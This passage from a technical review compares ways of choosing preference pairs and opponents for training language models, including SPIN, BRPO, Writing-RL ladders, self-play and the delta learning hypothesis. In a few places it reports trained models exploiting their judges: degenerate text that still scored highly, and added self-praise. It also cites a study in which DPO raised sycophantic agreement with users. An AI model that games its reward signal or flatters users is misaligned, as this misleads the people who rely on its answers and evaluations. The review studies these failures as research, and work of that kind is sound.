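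Chen and colleagues tested SPIN on a 7-billion-parameter model with 50,000 prompts from UltraChat. The model's average score on six benchmarks rose from 58.14 to 63.16 in four rounds. The first round added 2.66 points, the second 1.32, and the last two together about 1.04. Training longer on the first round's pairs did not match the second round's result, so renewing the losing responses helped. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the fixed winning responses limit how much the model can improve. OpenAI models wrote the UltraChat dialogues, although the paper describes them as human, so the limit in this experiment was the quality of another model's writing.

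Like DPO, SPIN also has the weakness that its loss depends only on the reward gap between winner and loser. *SPACE* (2025) found that the reward of the fixed texts can fall during SPIN training, and *Triplets Better Than Pairs* (2026) found that the model can end up giving them lower probability than its own texts. Both papers propose changes to the loss.

### Which fresh responses to label

Two samples from the current policy may not be the best pair to label. *PILAF* (Feng, Kwiatkowski et al., 2025) compares the DPO gradient with the gradient that would best raise the true reward minus the KL penalty. Let Δr* be the pair's true difference in reward and Δr_θ the difference implied by the policy, calculated from β log(π/π_ref) for each response. The ideal update depends on Δr* − Δr_θ, but the DPO update depends on σ(Δr*) − σ(Δr_θ). The sigmoid is flat at large differences, so DPO gives too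 little weight to errors on pairs that the policy already separates widely.

PILAF corrects for this by sampling such pairs more often. In its theoretical form, the extra sampling is inversely proportional to the slope of the sigmoid at Δr_θ. Compared with ordinary sampling, a pair with a four-point difference comes up about 14 times as often as a level pair. Half the time, the practical version samples both responses from the current policy. Otherwise it samples one response from each of two altered policies, whose scores for the next token are

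(1 + β) × h_policy − β × h_ref and (1 − β) × h_policy + β × h_ref

h_policy and h_ref are the scores that the current policy and the reference policy give each possible token before the softmax. One altered policy exaggerates what training has changed so far, and the other partly reverses it. Suppose the current policy favours one word over another by 3 points and the reference policy favours it by 1. With β = 0.1, the altered policies favour it by 3.2 and 2.8. These shifts are small for a single word but add up over a long text.

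The altered policies need two models to produce each token, so sampling takes 1.5 times as much computation in PILAF as in ordinary online DPO, for the same number of labels. Feng and colleagues tested PILAF on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, with a reward model in place of human labellers. In iterative DPO, PILAF reached the other methods' final rewards in about 40% less training time. In online DPO, its final reward was almost the same as with ordinary sampling, −4.88 against −4.96, but its KL divergence from the reference policy was 15.4 instead of 21.5. The same reward model also scored the final results, so the experiment doesn't show whether people would prefer them.

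*Bootstrapping LLMs via Preference-Based Policy Optimization* (Chen Jia, 2026) adds a separate exploring policy. The method, PbPO, represents each response as a list of numerical features and records how the responses in earlier pairs differed. The exploring policy learns to write responses that differ from the previous policy's in ways that earlier pairs rarely covered. A judge, GPT-4 in the experiments, compares one response from each policy. The main policy then trains to beat the previous one under the least favourable reward model that still fits the recorded preferences well, which makes the main policy less likely to exploit a gap in the data.

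After 300 rounds of 32 pairs each, PbPO raised Llama 2 7B's average accuracy on five reasoning and knowledge benchmarks to about 57%, compared with 50.8% for online DPO and 49.7% for offline DPO. Removing the exploring policy lowered accuracy, but replacing the cautious second step with ordinary reward-model training lowered it much more, so exploration probably accounts for the smaller part of the gain. Online DPO beat offline DPO by only about one point, far less than in Lanchantin and colleagues' experiments, possibly because the offline pairs here included responses from models with 70 billion parameters or more.

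### Cost, delay and narrow sampling

The most obvious objection is the number of labels required. Guo and colleagues saw a visible change in the model's behaviour only after about 2,000 steps, or 256,000 samples, which is far too many for one person to label. Sampling can be expensive too. *OffSeeker* (2026), which trains agents to carry out long research tasks, avoids online training for this reason and uses DPO on about 21,000 stored pairs. The agent wrote those pairs before DPO began, so even this cheaper method starts with data from the agent's own policy.

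Choosing pairs carefully can greatly reduce the number of labels needed. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) update the reward model and the policy as labels arrive, and use the reward model's uncertainty to guide exploration. With Google's Gemma models, they needed fewer than 20,000 labels to match offline training on 200,000. Their method also adds a small positive amount to each reward signal, so fresh sampling is not the only reason they needed fewer labels.

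When people judge the pairs, labels can't arrive at every training step. Lambert describes a typical contract with a labelling company as six weeks of weekly deliveries, and a small one costs around $500,000. Teams use the early batches mainly to refine the instructions, and hope to see the model improve by week four or five. If they keep training while they wait for a batch, its labels will be for responses from an older version of the model. Pausing training until the batch arrives avoids this, because staleness depends on the number of updates, not days. Iterative DPO suits this schedule, but each round then takes weeks. A language model can judge pairs immediately, but the result then depends on how good a judge it is.

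A harder problem is that a policy trained only on its own samples gets labels only for the kinds of responses it already writes. In Kim and colleagues' theory, online training is fast only if the first batch is large enough to contain some information about the target. If the initial policy almost never writes a good response, that batch may have to be enormous.

Training can also make the samples more alike. In Lanchantin and colleagues' mathematics runs, the policy's next-token choices became much less varied under both online DPO and GRPO, and a bonus for variety did not reliably prevent this. The effect was weaker in chat. According to Feng and colleagues, a label is most informative when the two responses are about equally good but would change the policy's parameters in very different ways. Two nearly identical essays meet only the first condition, so a pair from the current model can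 be as uninformative as an outdated one.

Most exploration methods for online training add a bonus to a DPO-style loss to encourage a wider range of responses, according to *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026). Kim and colleagues propose drawing half of each batch from the current policy and half from a fixed distribution, calculated before training to cover all the relevant differences between responses. In their simplified setting, two rounds are then enough, however poor the initial policy's coverage. Calculating such a distribution for a real language model would be much harder, because it requires a suitable list of features and a separate calculation for every prompt.

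## The view that the reference response should improve with the model

Fresh preference pairs keep both responses in a comparison current. A smaller change is to keep rewarding each new response for beating one reference response, but replace the reference as the policy improves so that the win rate stays near one half. The new reference, or opponent, can be another current sample from the policy, the next in a prepared series of increasingly strong texts, or the output of a slowly updated copy of the policy.

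### A random sample as the opponent

Jia and colleagues take the opponent for *Writing-Zero* from the policy's own samples. Their algorithm, bootstrapped relative policy optimisation or BRPO, handles a prompt as follows:

1. The policy samples a group of responses, for example 16.
2. The algorithm picks one of them at random as the reference.
3. The judge, a language model, compares every response in the group with the reference. It writes down criteria for the prompt, then a critique of the two texts, and gives each text a score from 0 to 10.
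4. A response earns +1 if it outscores the reference and −1 otherwise. If the judge votes more than once, the response has to win every vote.
5. If the group's mean reward is above 0.6 or below −0.6, the algorithm drops the prompt. Otherwise each reward serves directly as the advantage. BRPO neither subtracts the group mean nor divides by the standard deviation.

The reference serves for one group only, so it is exactly as old as the responses it meets.

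Jia and colleagues leave out the normalisation because, they argue, the advantages already average zero. The reference and any other response are draws from the same policy, so each is equally likely to be the better one. But step 4 counts a tie as a loss, which breaks the symmetry. If two responses tie with probability τ, each wins with probability (1 − τ)/2, and the average reward is

(1 − τ)/2 − (1 + τ)/2 = −τ

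The reference lowers the average slightly more, since it belongs to the group and can only tie with itself. With 16 responses and a tie rate of 10%, the average is about −0.16. Exact ties should be rare because the judge's scores have decimals, but voting twice lowers the average much more than they do. Suppose each vote picks the better of two texts 70% of the time. The better text then wins both votes 49% of the time and the worse one 9%, so the average reward is −0.42.

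The claim is therefore not quite right, though the error is mostly harmless. A constant shift in every reward acts like a baseline and only makes individual updates noisier. The error matters if some kinds of response tie more often than others. Because a tie earns −1, an essay style that wins 30% of its comparisons, loses 10% and ties the rest earns −0.4 on average. Another style that wins 45% and loses 55% earns −0.1, so BRPO favours it, although it loses more often than it wins. A reward of 0 for ties would reverse that order.

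If the judge ranks all 16 responses consistently, the filter in step 5 prevents BRPO from ever rewarding the best response more than the fourth best. When the reference is the k-th best, k − 1 responses earn +1 and the other 17 − k earn −1, so the filter keeps the prompt only if k is between 5 and 13. It drops 44% of prompts, and this share doesn't grow as the policy improves. Against a fixed reference that the policy beats 90% of the time, it would drop 93%. The average reward across the surviving groups is exactly zero, but the four best responses earn +1 in every one of them. BRPO can teach the difference between the best and the fourth best only later, once the policy writes so well that a response of the old fourth-best standard ranks lower in its group.

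### What the Writing-Zero results can show

Jia and colleagues started from Qwen3-32B-Base, a model without instruction tuning. They trained one copy with BRPO and the pairwise judge, and another with GRPO and a scalar reward model, which scores one text at a time. They then evaluated the models on 211 writing prompts, using a separate reward model they had fitted to human preferences. The BRPO model scored 3.84, the GRPO model 2.83 and the original model 1.23.

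On the public benchmark WritingBench, however, GRPO scored higher than BRPO, 8.87 to 8.29. Jia and colleagues strike out the GRPO score because that model's responses had degenerated into largely unreadable text, which the benchmark still rated highly. The collapse also accounts for part of the gap between 3.84 and 2.83, which complicates that comparison. When both methods started from a model that had already learned from example responses, the gap was much smaller, 3.93 against 3.69. Human evaluators compared those two models on 166 prompts and preferred the BRPO model on 28, the GRPO model on 18 and neither on 120. If the models were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 18% of the time.

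These runs changed the judge and the algorithm together, and the GRPO runs had no reference response, so the results can't show that a moving reference is better than a fixed one. They do give some support to judging responses by comparison. The pairwise judge agreed with human choices less often than the scalar model did (57.5% against 64.7% on creative-writing pairs, and 54.8% against 62.8% on everyday-writing pairs), but training with it still produced the better policies.

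Needless explanation and self-praise took up under 5% of the BRPO model's average response, compared with more than a fifth for the GRPO model. One explanation is that comparisons among the policy's own samples are harder to exploit. If all the samples share a trick, it can't decide a comparison between two of them, but it could keep winning against an old reference that lacks it. However, an essay with slightly more self-praise could still beat one with slightly less, so some incentive would remain. Alternatively, the pairwise judge may have been less likely to reward such text.

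### A ladder of stronger references

A sample from the current policy is rarely much better than the policy. *Writing-RL*, which trains models to write long articles, brings in stronger opponents from outside. Before training, the initial policy and four other models (Qwen-Plus, GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 and DeepSeek-R1) each answered every prompt, and a judge model graded the answers. The researchers selected about 3,000 prompts on which the policy's answer trailed the best one by a wide margin. For each prompt they sorted the answers from worst to best, which gives a ladder of references. Training then works like this:

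1. Each prompt starts on the lowest rung, where the reference is about as good as the initial policy's own work.
2. The policy writes a response, and the judge compares it with the current reference. A win earns 1, a tie 0.5 and a loss 0. The judge always reads the policy's response second. Such judges tend to favour the first text, so the response starts at a disadvantage.
3. PPO updates the policy.
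4. After a win, the prompt moves up one rung. After a tie or a loss it stays where it is.

Each prompt moves to stronger references at its own pace, so an easy prompt can face its strongest reference while a hard one still faces one of its weakest. A single win is enough to move up, so even a policy that beats the reference only 30% of the time will do so after about three attempts on average. Prompts never move back down, so a judging error can only make the reference too strong. With five answers, a prompt reaches its last reference after four wins. That reference then stays fixed, and the policy can become too strong for it too.

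The experiments with fixed references explain why the ladder starts so low. *Writing-RL* trained the same 7-billion-parameter model against several sets of references that never changed:

| Fixed references | WritingBench score | Change from no reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 83.71 | |
| The policy's own texts | 86.80 | +3.09 |
| Qwen-Plus | 86.98 | +3.27 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 86.15 | +2.44 |
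| Best available | 82.51 | −1.20 |

Using the policy's own texts as weak references led to rapid saturation, but the final score was only 0.18 points lower than with Qwen-Plus references. That difference is smaller than the standard deviation of 0.23 across repeated evaluations of the Qwen-Plus model.

The best available references did far more damage than the weak ones and left the model worse than it was before reinforcement learning. The model won too rarely early in training, which made learning unstable, and the judge's bias against the second text can only have made wins rarer. If these results are typical, raising the standard too early is worse than raising it too late. They don't show what would happen in a much longer run, where the weak references would have been useless for a larger share of training.

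A separate ablation tested the order of difficulty. Averaged over three writing benchmarks, the model scored 82.17 before reinforcement learning, 83.41 when training mixed easy and hard comparisons throughout, 83.83 when training used two preset stages, and 84.49 with the ladder. Training without a curriculum therefore produced more than half of the total gain. The ladder's lead of 0.66 over the preset stages is hard to interpret, because the standard deviations were 0.37 and 0.54. Where *Writing-RL* describes how it calculated standard deviations, it used repeated evaluations of one trained model, and a second training run might differ by more.

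Neither experiment directly compares the ladder with a single fixed reference for each prompt. The closest comparison is between the WritingBench scores of 87.23 for the ladder and 86.98 for fixed Qwen-Plus references, but the ladder run also used a second set of training prompts.

### A slowly updated copy as the opponent

Gong, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *OneReward*, train a model that edits images, for instance by filling in a masked region or removing an object. Their paper calls the opponent a reference model, but its job is to generate the image that the policy has to beat, and it plays no part in a KL penalty. In the variant with a moving opponent, one step goes as follows:

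1. The policy and the opponent receive the same image, mask and instruction, and start from different random noise.
2. The opponent generates a finished image. The policy removes only part of the noise and then predicts the finished image in one go, which saves computation.
3. A vision-language model answers whether the policy's image is better by a given criterion, such as structure or consistency with the surroundings. The reward is the probability it gives to "yes".
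4. The gradient of that probability runs back through the judge into the policy. The policy therefore learns from the judge's own sensitivity to changes in the image, without comparing the rewards of a group of samples.
5. The opponent's parameters move a little towards the policy's:

new opponent = τ × old opponent + (1 − τ) × policy

The opponent is a moving average of past policies, where τ is a number just below 1. The average age of these policies is τ/(1 − τ) updates, or 99 updates for τ = 0.99. If the policy gains 0.01 Bradley-Terry points per update and the opponent is about as good as the average of the past policies, the policy's lead settles at about one point, a win rate of 0.73. A smaller τ would reduce this lead. Against a fixed opponent, the lead would be four points after 400 updates, a win rate of 0.98.

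Gong and colleagues give two reasons for the design. First, it saves memory because the moving average of the policy also serves as the opponent, whereas the standard version stores a separate frozen opponent. Second, weak reference images may make comparisons too easy, which could encourage the policy to exploit the judge.

The paper reports no numbers for the moving opponent. It calls that version's performance highly competitive based on sample images, and it describes its diagram of the two reward schemes as only conceptual. Its measured results are for the standard version with the frozen opponent, where human raters found 69% of the filled-in images usable, compared with 52% for the best competitor. If anything, those results show how well a policy can do against an opponent that never improves.

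The loss function may be part of the reason. It stops raising the probability of "yes" once that probability exceeds a preset limit, which Gong and colleagues added to discourage exploitation of the judge. Against a frozen opponent, the policy eventually reaches the limit on many images and stops learning from them. A moving opponent keeps the probability lower, so the policy would reach the limit less often.

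### Fixed and moving opponents in one experiment

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) come closer to the missing comparison in *RRC*. They trained Llama and Qwen models with GRPO in groups of eight responses, using a judge that writes out its reasoning before it picks a winner. In one version, a response's reward is the number of other responses in its group that it beats, so the opponents improve with the policy. In the other, the reward is the number of wins against eight "anchors", which are responses from a fixed reference policy.

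The fixed opponents did about as well as the moving ones, or slightly better. In four settings with the Llama model, the two versions' AlpacaEval scores differed by at most 0.7 points. On WildBench, another chat benchmark, the fixed opponents led by 1.2 to 1.8 points in three settings and trailed by 0.1 in the fourth. They had the advantage of more comparisons, since eight responses against eight fixed opponents make 64, while all pairs in a group of eight make 28. Eight opponents of uneven quality also saturate later than one, because a model whose responses beat six of them can still improve to beat all eight.

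Another run in the same study used a reference that changed with the policy: the response the current policy produces by picking the most likely token at each step. The reward was the probability the judge assigned to a win. With the smaller judge and a policy that reasons before answering, this run scored 31.4 on AlpacaEval, compared with 35.8 for the fixed anchors. Wang and colleagues attribute the lower score to the judge's probabilities, which tend to end up close to 0 or 1 when a judge writes out its reasoning first. How wins are converted into reward may therefore matter more than whether the reference changes with the policy, at least over a training run of this length.

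### What a policy learns by beating its own samples

An opponent from the current policy changes what training maximises, and Yu (2026), in *Ordinal Credit Assignment*, works out how. Let c(y, y′) be +1 if response y beats y′, −1 if it loses and 0 for a tie. The win rate of y against policy π, on a scale from −1 to +1, is

W_π(y) = average of c(y, y′) over responses y′ drawn from π

Yu's first lemma shows that if each response's advantage is its average result against the other samples in the group, the expected advantage is exactly W_π(y). The other samples are independent draws from π, so each comparison is an unbiased estimate of W_π(y), and so is their average. The expected update is therefore the gradient of the win rate against a frozen copy of the current policy, and the next update uses a newer copy. A single random opponent gives the same expected value with more noise, so the lemma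 covers BRPO except for how it treats ties.

Suppose a policy writes weak essays half the time, fair ones 30% of the time and good ones 20% of the time, and the judge always prefers the better kind. If the reward is an essay's win rate minus its loss rate against the policy's own essays, a good essay gets 0.8, a fair one 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 and a weak one −0.5. If training improves all three kinds equally, these rewards stay the same, so they don't saturate as they would against an old reference.

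For a simple policy with one adjustable score per response, Yu shows that each score changes at the rate π(y) × W_π(y), here 0.16, 0.09 and −0.25. Updates stop only when everything the policy writes is equally good. If better responses are possible, this balance is unstable, because a small share of them would win nearly every comparison and grow. In about 3% of 200,000 randomly generated cases, however, the share of the best responses temporarily fell while the second best displaced the rest.

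Those results assume that each response has a definite quality. If quality varies, the response with the highest win rate may not have the highest average reward. In Yu's counterexample, the first option always yields a reward of 0. The second yields 1 with probability 0.9 and −20 with probability 0.1, an average of −1.1. Training moves towards the second option because it wins nine comparisons in ten and loses one, a net win rate of 0.8. Training would also favour an essay style that is usually a little livelier but invents a damaging fact one time in ten.

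This happens because wins are counted without regard to their size. Moving opponents are not the cause, since the risky option would also beat a fixed reference worth 0 nine times in ten. GRPO's division by the standard deviation has a similar effect even with numerical rewards, and in Yu's tests it led to the risky option in all 20 runs.

A policy compared with its own samples always wins half the time on average, so its reward doesn't measure progress on a fixed scale. Comparisons also become harder as good responses grow more alike. *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026) keeps an outside standard by training coding agents on tasks where a verifier decides whether each attempt passes. The current policy also judges the attempts, but it compares only those with the same result, and the method limits the extra reward so that a pass always counts for more than a failure. The policy can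 therefore learn even from a group in which every attempt fails, because the method rewards the one that came closest.

### When preferences run in a circle

A Bradley-Terry judge puts all responses on one scale, but real judges may not. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) points out that they can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Suppose a judge prefers concise essays to vivid ones 80% of the time, vivid essays to thorough ones 70% of the time, and thorough essays to concise ones 60% of the time. No set of scores can reproduce these choices. The best essay to write then depends on which fixed reference the developer chose: a thorough essay against a concise reference, a concise essay against a vivid one, and a vivid essay against a thorough one.

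*A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) replaces that arbitrary choice with a game between two policies. The aim is to find a minimax winner, a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. In the essay example, the minimax winner is a mixture of one third concise, one sixth vivid and one half thorough essays, and each style wins 50% of comparisons with it. The paper's algorithm, self-play preference optimisation (SPO), searches for a minimax winner by having one policy play both sides. Each attempt's reward is the share of the policy's other current attempts that it beats.

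This reward doesn't guarantee that the policy will converge. When concise essays are common, thorough ones earn more reward. Once thorough essays become common, vivid ones earn more, and then concise ones again. With suitable update rules, the average of the policies over training approaches the minimax winner, but the latest policy may keep cycling.

Nash learning from human feedback applies the same game to language models, with a penalty for straying from a reference policy. The survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) treats a similarly named method, SPPO, as a special case. In each round, SPPO samples several responses per prompt, estimates each one's chance P of beating the current policy, and trains the new policy so that

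log[π_new(y|x) / π_old(y|x)] is close to η × (P − 1/2)

η sets the size of the step. A response that wins half its comparisons keeps its probability, and one that wins more becomes more likely. The previous policy is both the opponent and the reference policy here, so both move in every round.

Wang and colleagues deal with cycles inside each group. In a three-way cycle, every response has one win, so counting wins can't separate them. Their judge votes several times on each pair, and the algorithm looks for the ranking that contradicts the fewest votes. If the votes are 7 to 1 for A over B, 6 to 2 for B over C and 5 to 3 for C over A, that ranking is A, B, C, which goes against only the closest result, C over A. This gives training a clear direction, but it treats a real disagreement between criteria as a judging error.

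The experimental case for self-play comes mostly from simulated control tasks. SPO's own paper reports faster learning than with reward models, but Yu's results are mixed. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, SPO reached an average return of 2,564, compared with 1,827 for PPO with a learned reward model. On a lunar landing task, SPO reached only 102, compared with 205 for PPO. Yu derived the comparisons from numerical returns, so they contained no cycles and didn't test the case where SPO's theoretical argument is strongest.

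### How many comparisons to buy

Comparing all pairs in a group of G responses takes G(G − 1)/2 comparisons, or twice as many if the judge reads each pair in both orders. A group of 16 has 120 pairs. Comparing the other responses with one chosen at random takes only 15 comparisons, about as many as a fixed reference would need, so BRPO keeps its reference current without extra judging. *Think Before You Score* (2026) notes that using a single random reference makes the rewards depend on which response is chosen.

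Comparing each response with a single reference loses detail about the ranking. With a consistent judge and no filter, the responses ranked i and j in a group of 16 get different rewards only if the reference is the lower of the two or lies between them, which has a probability of (j − i)/16. Neighbours in the ranking therefore get different rewards in only one group out of 16, while all-pairs comparison separates them every time. Averaged over many groups, a single reference still favours the better response, but the result of one comparison has 15 times the variance of an average over 15 independent opponents.

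In *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026) measured how much the extra comparisons help. They trained Qwen3-1.7B on 1,000 chat prompts with eight responses each, and prompted the same small model to judge the responses by scoring them. In their pivot method, one response is picked at random as the reference, or pivot, for the other seven. The method resembles BRPO, except that the judge reads each pair in both orders, the rewards are scores instead of wins and losses, and the pivot's reward is its own average score.

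| What the judge reads | Number per prompt | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | ArenaHard, hard prompts | ArenaHard, creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | | 37.5 | 6.4 | 6.9 |
| Single responses | 8 | 40.1 | 5.3 | 12.4 |
| Pairs with one pivot | 7 pairs | 41.0 | 6.3 | 13.9 |
| All pairs | 28 pairs | 43.9 | 8.5 | 14.7 |
| All triplets | 56 triplets | 42.0 | 10.1 | 13.1 |

The pivot method did slightly better than scoring single responses in these columns, but on hard prompts it produced no gain over the untrained model. On AlpacaEval without the correction for length, it scored 42.8, below the 46.2 for single scores. Comparing all pairs beat the pivot method everywhere, although the difference in creative writing is within the error margins. A stronger judge might narrow the gap, because such a small judge makes many mistakes and more comparisons average them out. Still,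 this is the closest available test of BRPO's way of saving comparisons, and making fewer comparisons lost most of the benefit of comparing responses.

When labels are limited, comparing every pair of attempts at a few points may work better than making a few comparisons at every point. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, Yu compared all pairs at every tenth time step and kept 99% of the return achieved with the full labelling budget. Pairing each attempt with one other random attempt at every step used more labels but kept only 81%. However, neighbouring time steps in a simulation are much more alike than different prompts are, so a developer who skipped nine in ten prompts would lose more than Yu did.

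The ladder in *Writing-RL* incurs much of its cost before training. Preparing the references and selecting the prompts took about $609 in fees for outside models and 76 GPU hours. Each training run then cost roughly $54 for the judge, which makes one comparison per response, in one order.

Asking a judge to rank a whole group at once could take much less computation than comparing every pair separately, because one ranking orders all the pairs. Yu tested this with two Gemini models on written descriptions of simulated lunar landings, about seven to a group. The rankings put a pair in the true order 64% and 66% of the time, almost the same as direct comparisons of two descriptions, while scoring each description separately did so 57% and 55% of the time. The descriptions were short lists of facts, and ranking 16 long essays may be much harder for a judge.

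## The view that a fixed dataset is enough if it is well chosen

Fresh samples and moving opponents require new responses and new judgements throughout training. Developers who store their preference pairs collect both once and can reuse them in any number of runs. They can also filter the data before the model learns from it. For the models in *Olmo 3* (2025), the Allen Institute for AI removed irrelevant topics, prompts that overlapped with its benchmarks, and any preferred responses that named other model developers.

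Stored pairs also make runs easier to compare, because the data stay the same when something else changes. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) reports that DPO on pairs from Olmo 3 lowered the Instella model's accuracy. The same recipe did not harm a model with an ordinary architecture, so the pairs alone could not be the cause. The Instella model is a mixture of experts, which sends each token through only some of its parts. With the mechanisms that spread tokens evenly among those parts switched off, DPO improved the responses without damaging the model's reasoning.

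A stored pair can also contain a response that the policy would never write by itself, which matters most for a weak policy.

Researchers disagree about what makes a stored pair good. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* argues that the preferred response has to be strong. The other view is that the pair needs a reliable difference in quality, even if both responses are poor.

### Weak pairs that improve a stronger model

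Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* that the difference in quality between two responses can be enough for a model to learn from. A model trained to prefer a mediocre response to a bad one may learn what separates them, and then keep improving in that direction until its own responses are better than the mediocre one.

They first showed this with a feature that is easy to count. A Llama model with 3 billion parameters used 5.9 bold section headings per response on average. Training it to imitate responses with three headings lowered the average to 4.4. DPO on pairs where three headings were preferred to two raised it to 81, and the model turned nearly every word into a heading. Reversing the preference lowered the average to 1.1, and pairs with three headings on both sides left it almost unchanged, so the model learned from the pairs whether to use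 more or fewer headings, but not how many.

For a realistic test, Geng and colleagues took Tülu-3-8B-SFT, an 8-billion-parameter model that had learned from example responses but not yet from preferences. The original Tülu 3 recipe collected responses from models with as many as 72 billion parameters and paid about $10,000 for GPT-4o to judge them. Geng and colleagues kept the prompts but had one small model write every preferred response and a smaller model from the same family write every rejected one. They used no judge. The scores are averages over 11 benchmarks:

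| Training pairs | Score of the model that wrote the preferred responses | Score of the 8B model after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| Original Tülu 3 pairs | Several much larger models | 63.0 |

The pairs that matched the original recipe came from a model about as good as the one being trained, so they were not really weak. The two rows above them are better evidence for the hypothesis. The 1.5B model scored 11.4 points below the 8B model, but its responses helped raise the 8B model's score by 2.1 points.

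Model size was a good substitute for a judge. GPT-4o agreed with the size rule on 80.5% of the best-performing pairs, and training on GPT-4o's labels gave a score of 62.9, about the same as training on the size rule's labels.

Geng and colleagues then tried all 21 combinations of seven Qwen models. Larger quality differences between the preferred and rejected responses gave better results up to a difference of about 0.55 points on GPT-4o's five-point scale, then the benefit levelled off. Once the preferred response was as good as those of the model being trained, its quality mattered little. But the model got worse when the preferred responses came from the 72B model and the rejected ones from the 32B or 14B model. During training on those pairs, the probabilities of both responses fell. Since both were much better than the model's own writing, DPO may have taught it to avoid good responses.

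### Why a fixed difference still loses value

Geng and colleagues also proved a version of the hypothesis for a simple classifier. A student learns to prefer the labels of one teacher to those of a weaker teacher. Each model's accuracy depends only on the angle between its parameters and the ideal ones. Let α₀, α_c and α_r be the cosines of that angle for the student, the better teacher and the weaker teacher, with 1 for a perfect model. Under some further conditions on the training, the student improves if

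κ = (α_c − α_r) × (1 − α₀²) − α₀ × N > 0

N measures how much the difference between the teachers' errors overlaps with the student's own errors. With many parameters, unrelated errors are nearly perpendicular, so N is usually close to zero.

Suppose the teachers have cosines of 0.5 and 0.3 and the student has 0.8. The useful part of κ is 0.2 × 0.36 = 0.072, so the student improves if N is below 0.09, even though it is already better than both teachers.

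Under this formula, a fixed dataset also loses value as the student improves, even though its labels stay the same. If the student reaches 0.95, the useful part falls by 73%, to 0.0195. The harmful part falls by only 38% if the student's remaining errors still point in the same direction. By then, the student has probably also absorbed some of the teachers' errors, which increases N. Geng and colleagues therefore describe an optimal training length, after which the student starts to fit those errors.

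### Olmo 3 and recipes from 2026

The Allen Institute used the same approach for Olmo 3 Think, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. Training a 7B version further to imitate Qwen3-32B's responses lowered its average score from 70.3 to 64.5. The team then paired responses from Qwen3-32B with much worse ones from Qwen3-0.6B, and DPO on those pairs raised the score to 72.9. *Olmo 3* suggests that the preferred responses were weaker than the examples the model had already learned from. But Qwen3-32B itself scored 83.2 on the same benchmarks. The experiment therefore shows that pairs can still teach a model when imitation no longer does, but it doesn't show that weak responses are enough.

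The team followed DPO with on-policy reinforcement learning on tasks that mostly had automatic checks. In single runs, DPO alone raised the average from 70.1 to 72.7, reinforcement learning alone raised it to 71.9, and DPO followed by reinforcement learning raised it to 74.1. The stored pairs were useful preparation, but training on fresh samples still improved the result. The team also had to tune the number of pairs, because stopping DPO early gave better results.

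*Thomson* (2026) also uses DPO before reinforcement learning, to give the policy a good start with fewer resources. Its first DPO stage covers a broad mixture of preferences, and its second covers long research tasks. *OffSeeker* uses stored pairs instead of online training. It matches the agent's two best attempts at a task with its two worst, so that the attempts in each pair differ clearly.

### When the difference is mostly style

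A larger model usually writes better responses than a smaller one, but it also has different habits. In *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026) found that these differences can make model size an unreliable way to choose the preferred response. They trained OLMo2-1B-SFT on its original preference pairs, which came from many models and a language-model judge, and its average score on four benchmarks rose by 4.80 points. When only two models wrote the responses to the same prompts, the average change across several such pairs of models was −0.14 points.

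Let f be a feature of style, such as the use of bullet points. If the larger model uses it in a share p_c of its responses and the smaller model in a share p_r, someone who looks only at this feature can pick the preferred response with accuracy

1/2 + |p_c − p_r| / 2

With shares of 80% and 30%, the accuracy is 75%. Collecting more pairs from the same two models does not lower it, so DPO can keep reducing its loss by learning the habit instead of the quality. The experiment with bold headings shows how much DPO can amplify such a habit.

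On mathematics problems, a simple classifier using only formatting could tell two models' responses apart, well for one pair of models and perfectly for another. Policies trained on data from two models ranked their training pairs correctly much more often than policies trained on the original data, but their benchmark scores did not improve by a similar amount.

Curci and colleagues then drew responses from nine models, still without a judge. Average scores improved for three of the four policies they trained, with Gemma2-2B gaining 2.00 points instead of 0.82, but the judged data still gave clearly better results. These experiments make the style explanation plausible, but Curci and colleagues haven't shown that style caused the failure, because they did not remove the stylistic features and train again. Their pairs of models also differed from those used by Geng and colleagues. Geng and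 colleagues had used the size rule to raise a 7B OLMo 2 model from 50.0 to 55.0, slightly more than the model's original preference pairs did.

Developers can also inspect a dataset and miss the unwanted habits it teaches. *Olmo 3* describes a second model, without written reasoning, whose data combined size-rule pairs with pairs judged by GPT-4.1. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) measured how often a 7B Olmo 3 model agreed with users to please them. The rate more than doubled after DPO and remained high after reinforcement learning. It was higher after training only on size-rule pairs than after training only on judged pairs. The data was neutral in content, as the title indicates, so a developer reading the pairs might not have noticed a problem.

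### Models that learn more from stored pairs than from their own

If stored pairs were only a cheap substitute, fresh ones would give better results whenever developers could afford them. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice for Direct Preference Optimization*, found that this depends on the model. They trained five models with DPO for two rounds and used either stored pairs or pairs of the model's own responses in each round. The stored responses came from UltraFeedback, a public dataset with responses from many models. The same judge, PairRM, labelled both kinds of pairs. These are the models' win rates on AlpacaEval, in percent and corrected for length:

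| Model | Start | Stored | Own | Stored, then stored | Stored, then own | Own, then stored | Own, then own |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 24.6 | 27.7 | 34.0 | 27.8 | 40.6 | 36.4 | 44.5 |
| Zephyr-7B | 8.1 | 20.8 | 13.7 | 23.8 | 33.3 | 22.2 | 19.2 |
| Phi-2 (2.7B) | 5.8 | 6.0 | 4.2 | 6.4 | 4.9 | 5.7 | 5.6 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 5.4 | 7.2 | 4.9 | 9.3 | 7.7 | 7.1 | 5.8 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 1.8 | 1.3 | 1.0 | 2.5 | 2.0 | 2.8 | 2.2 |

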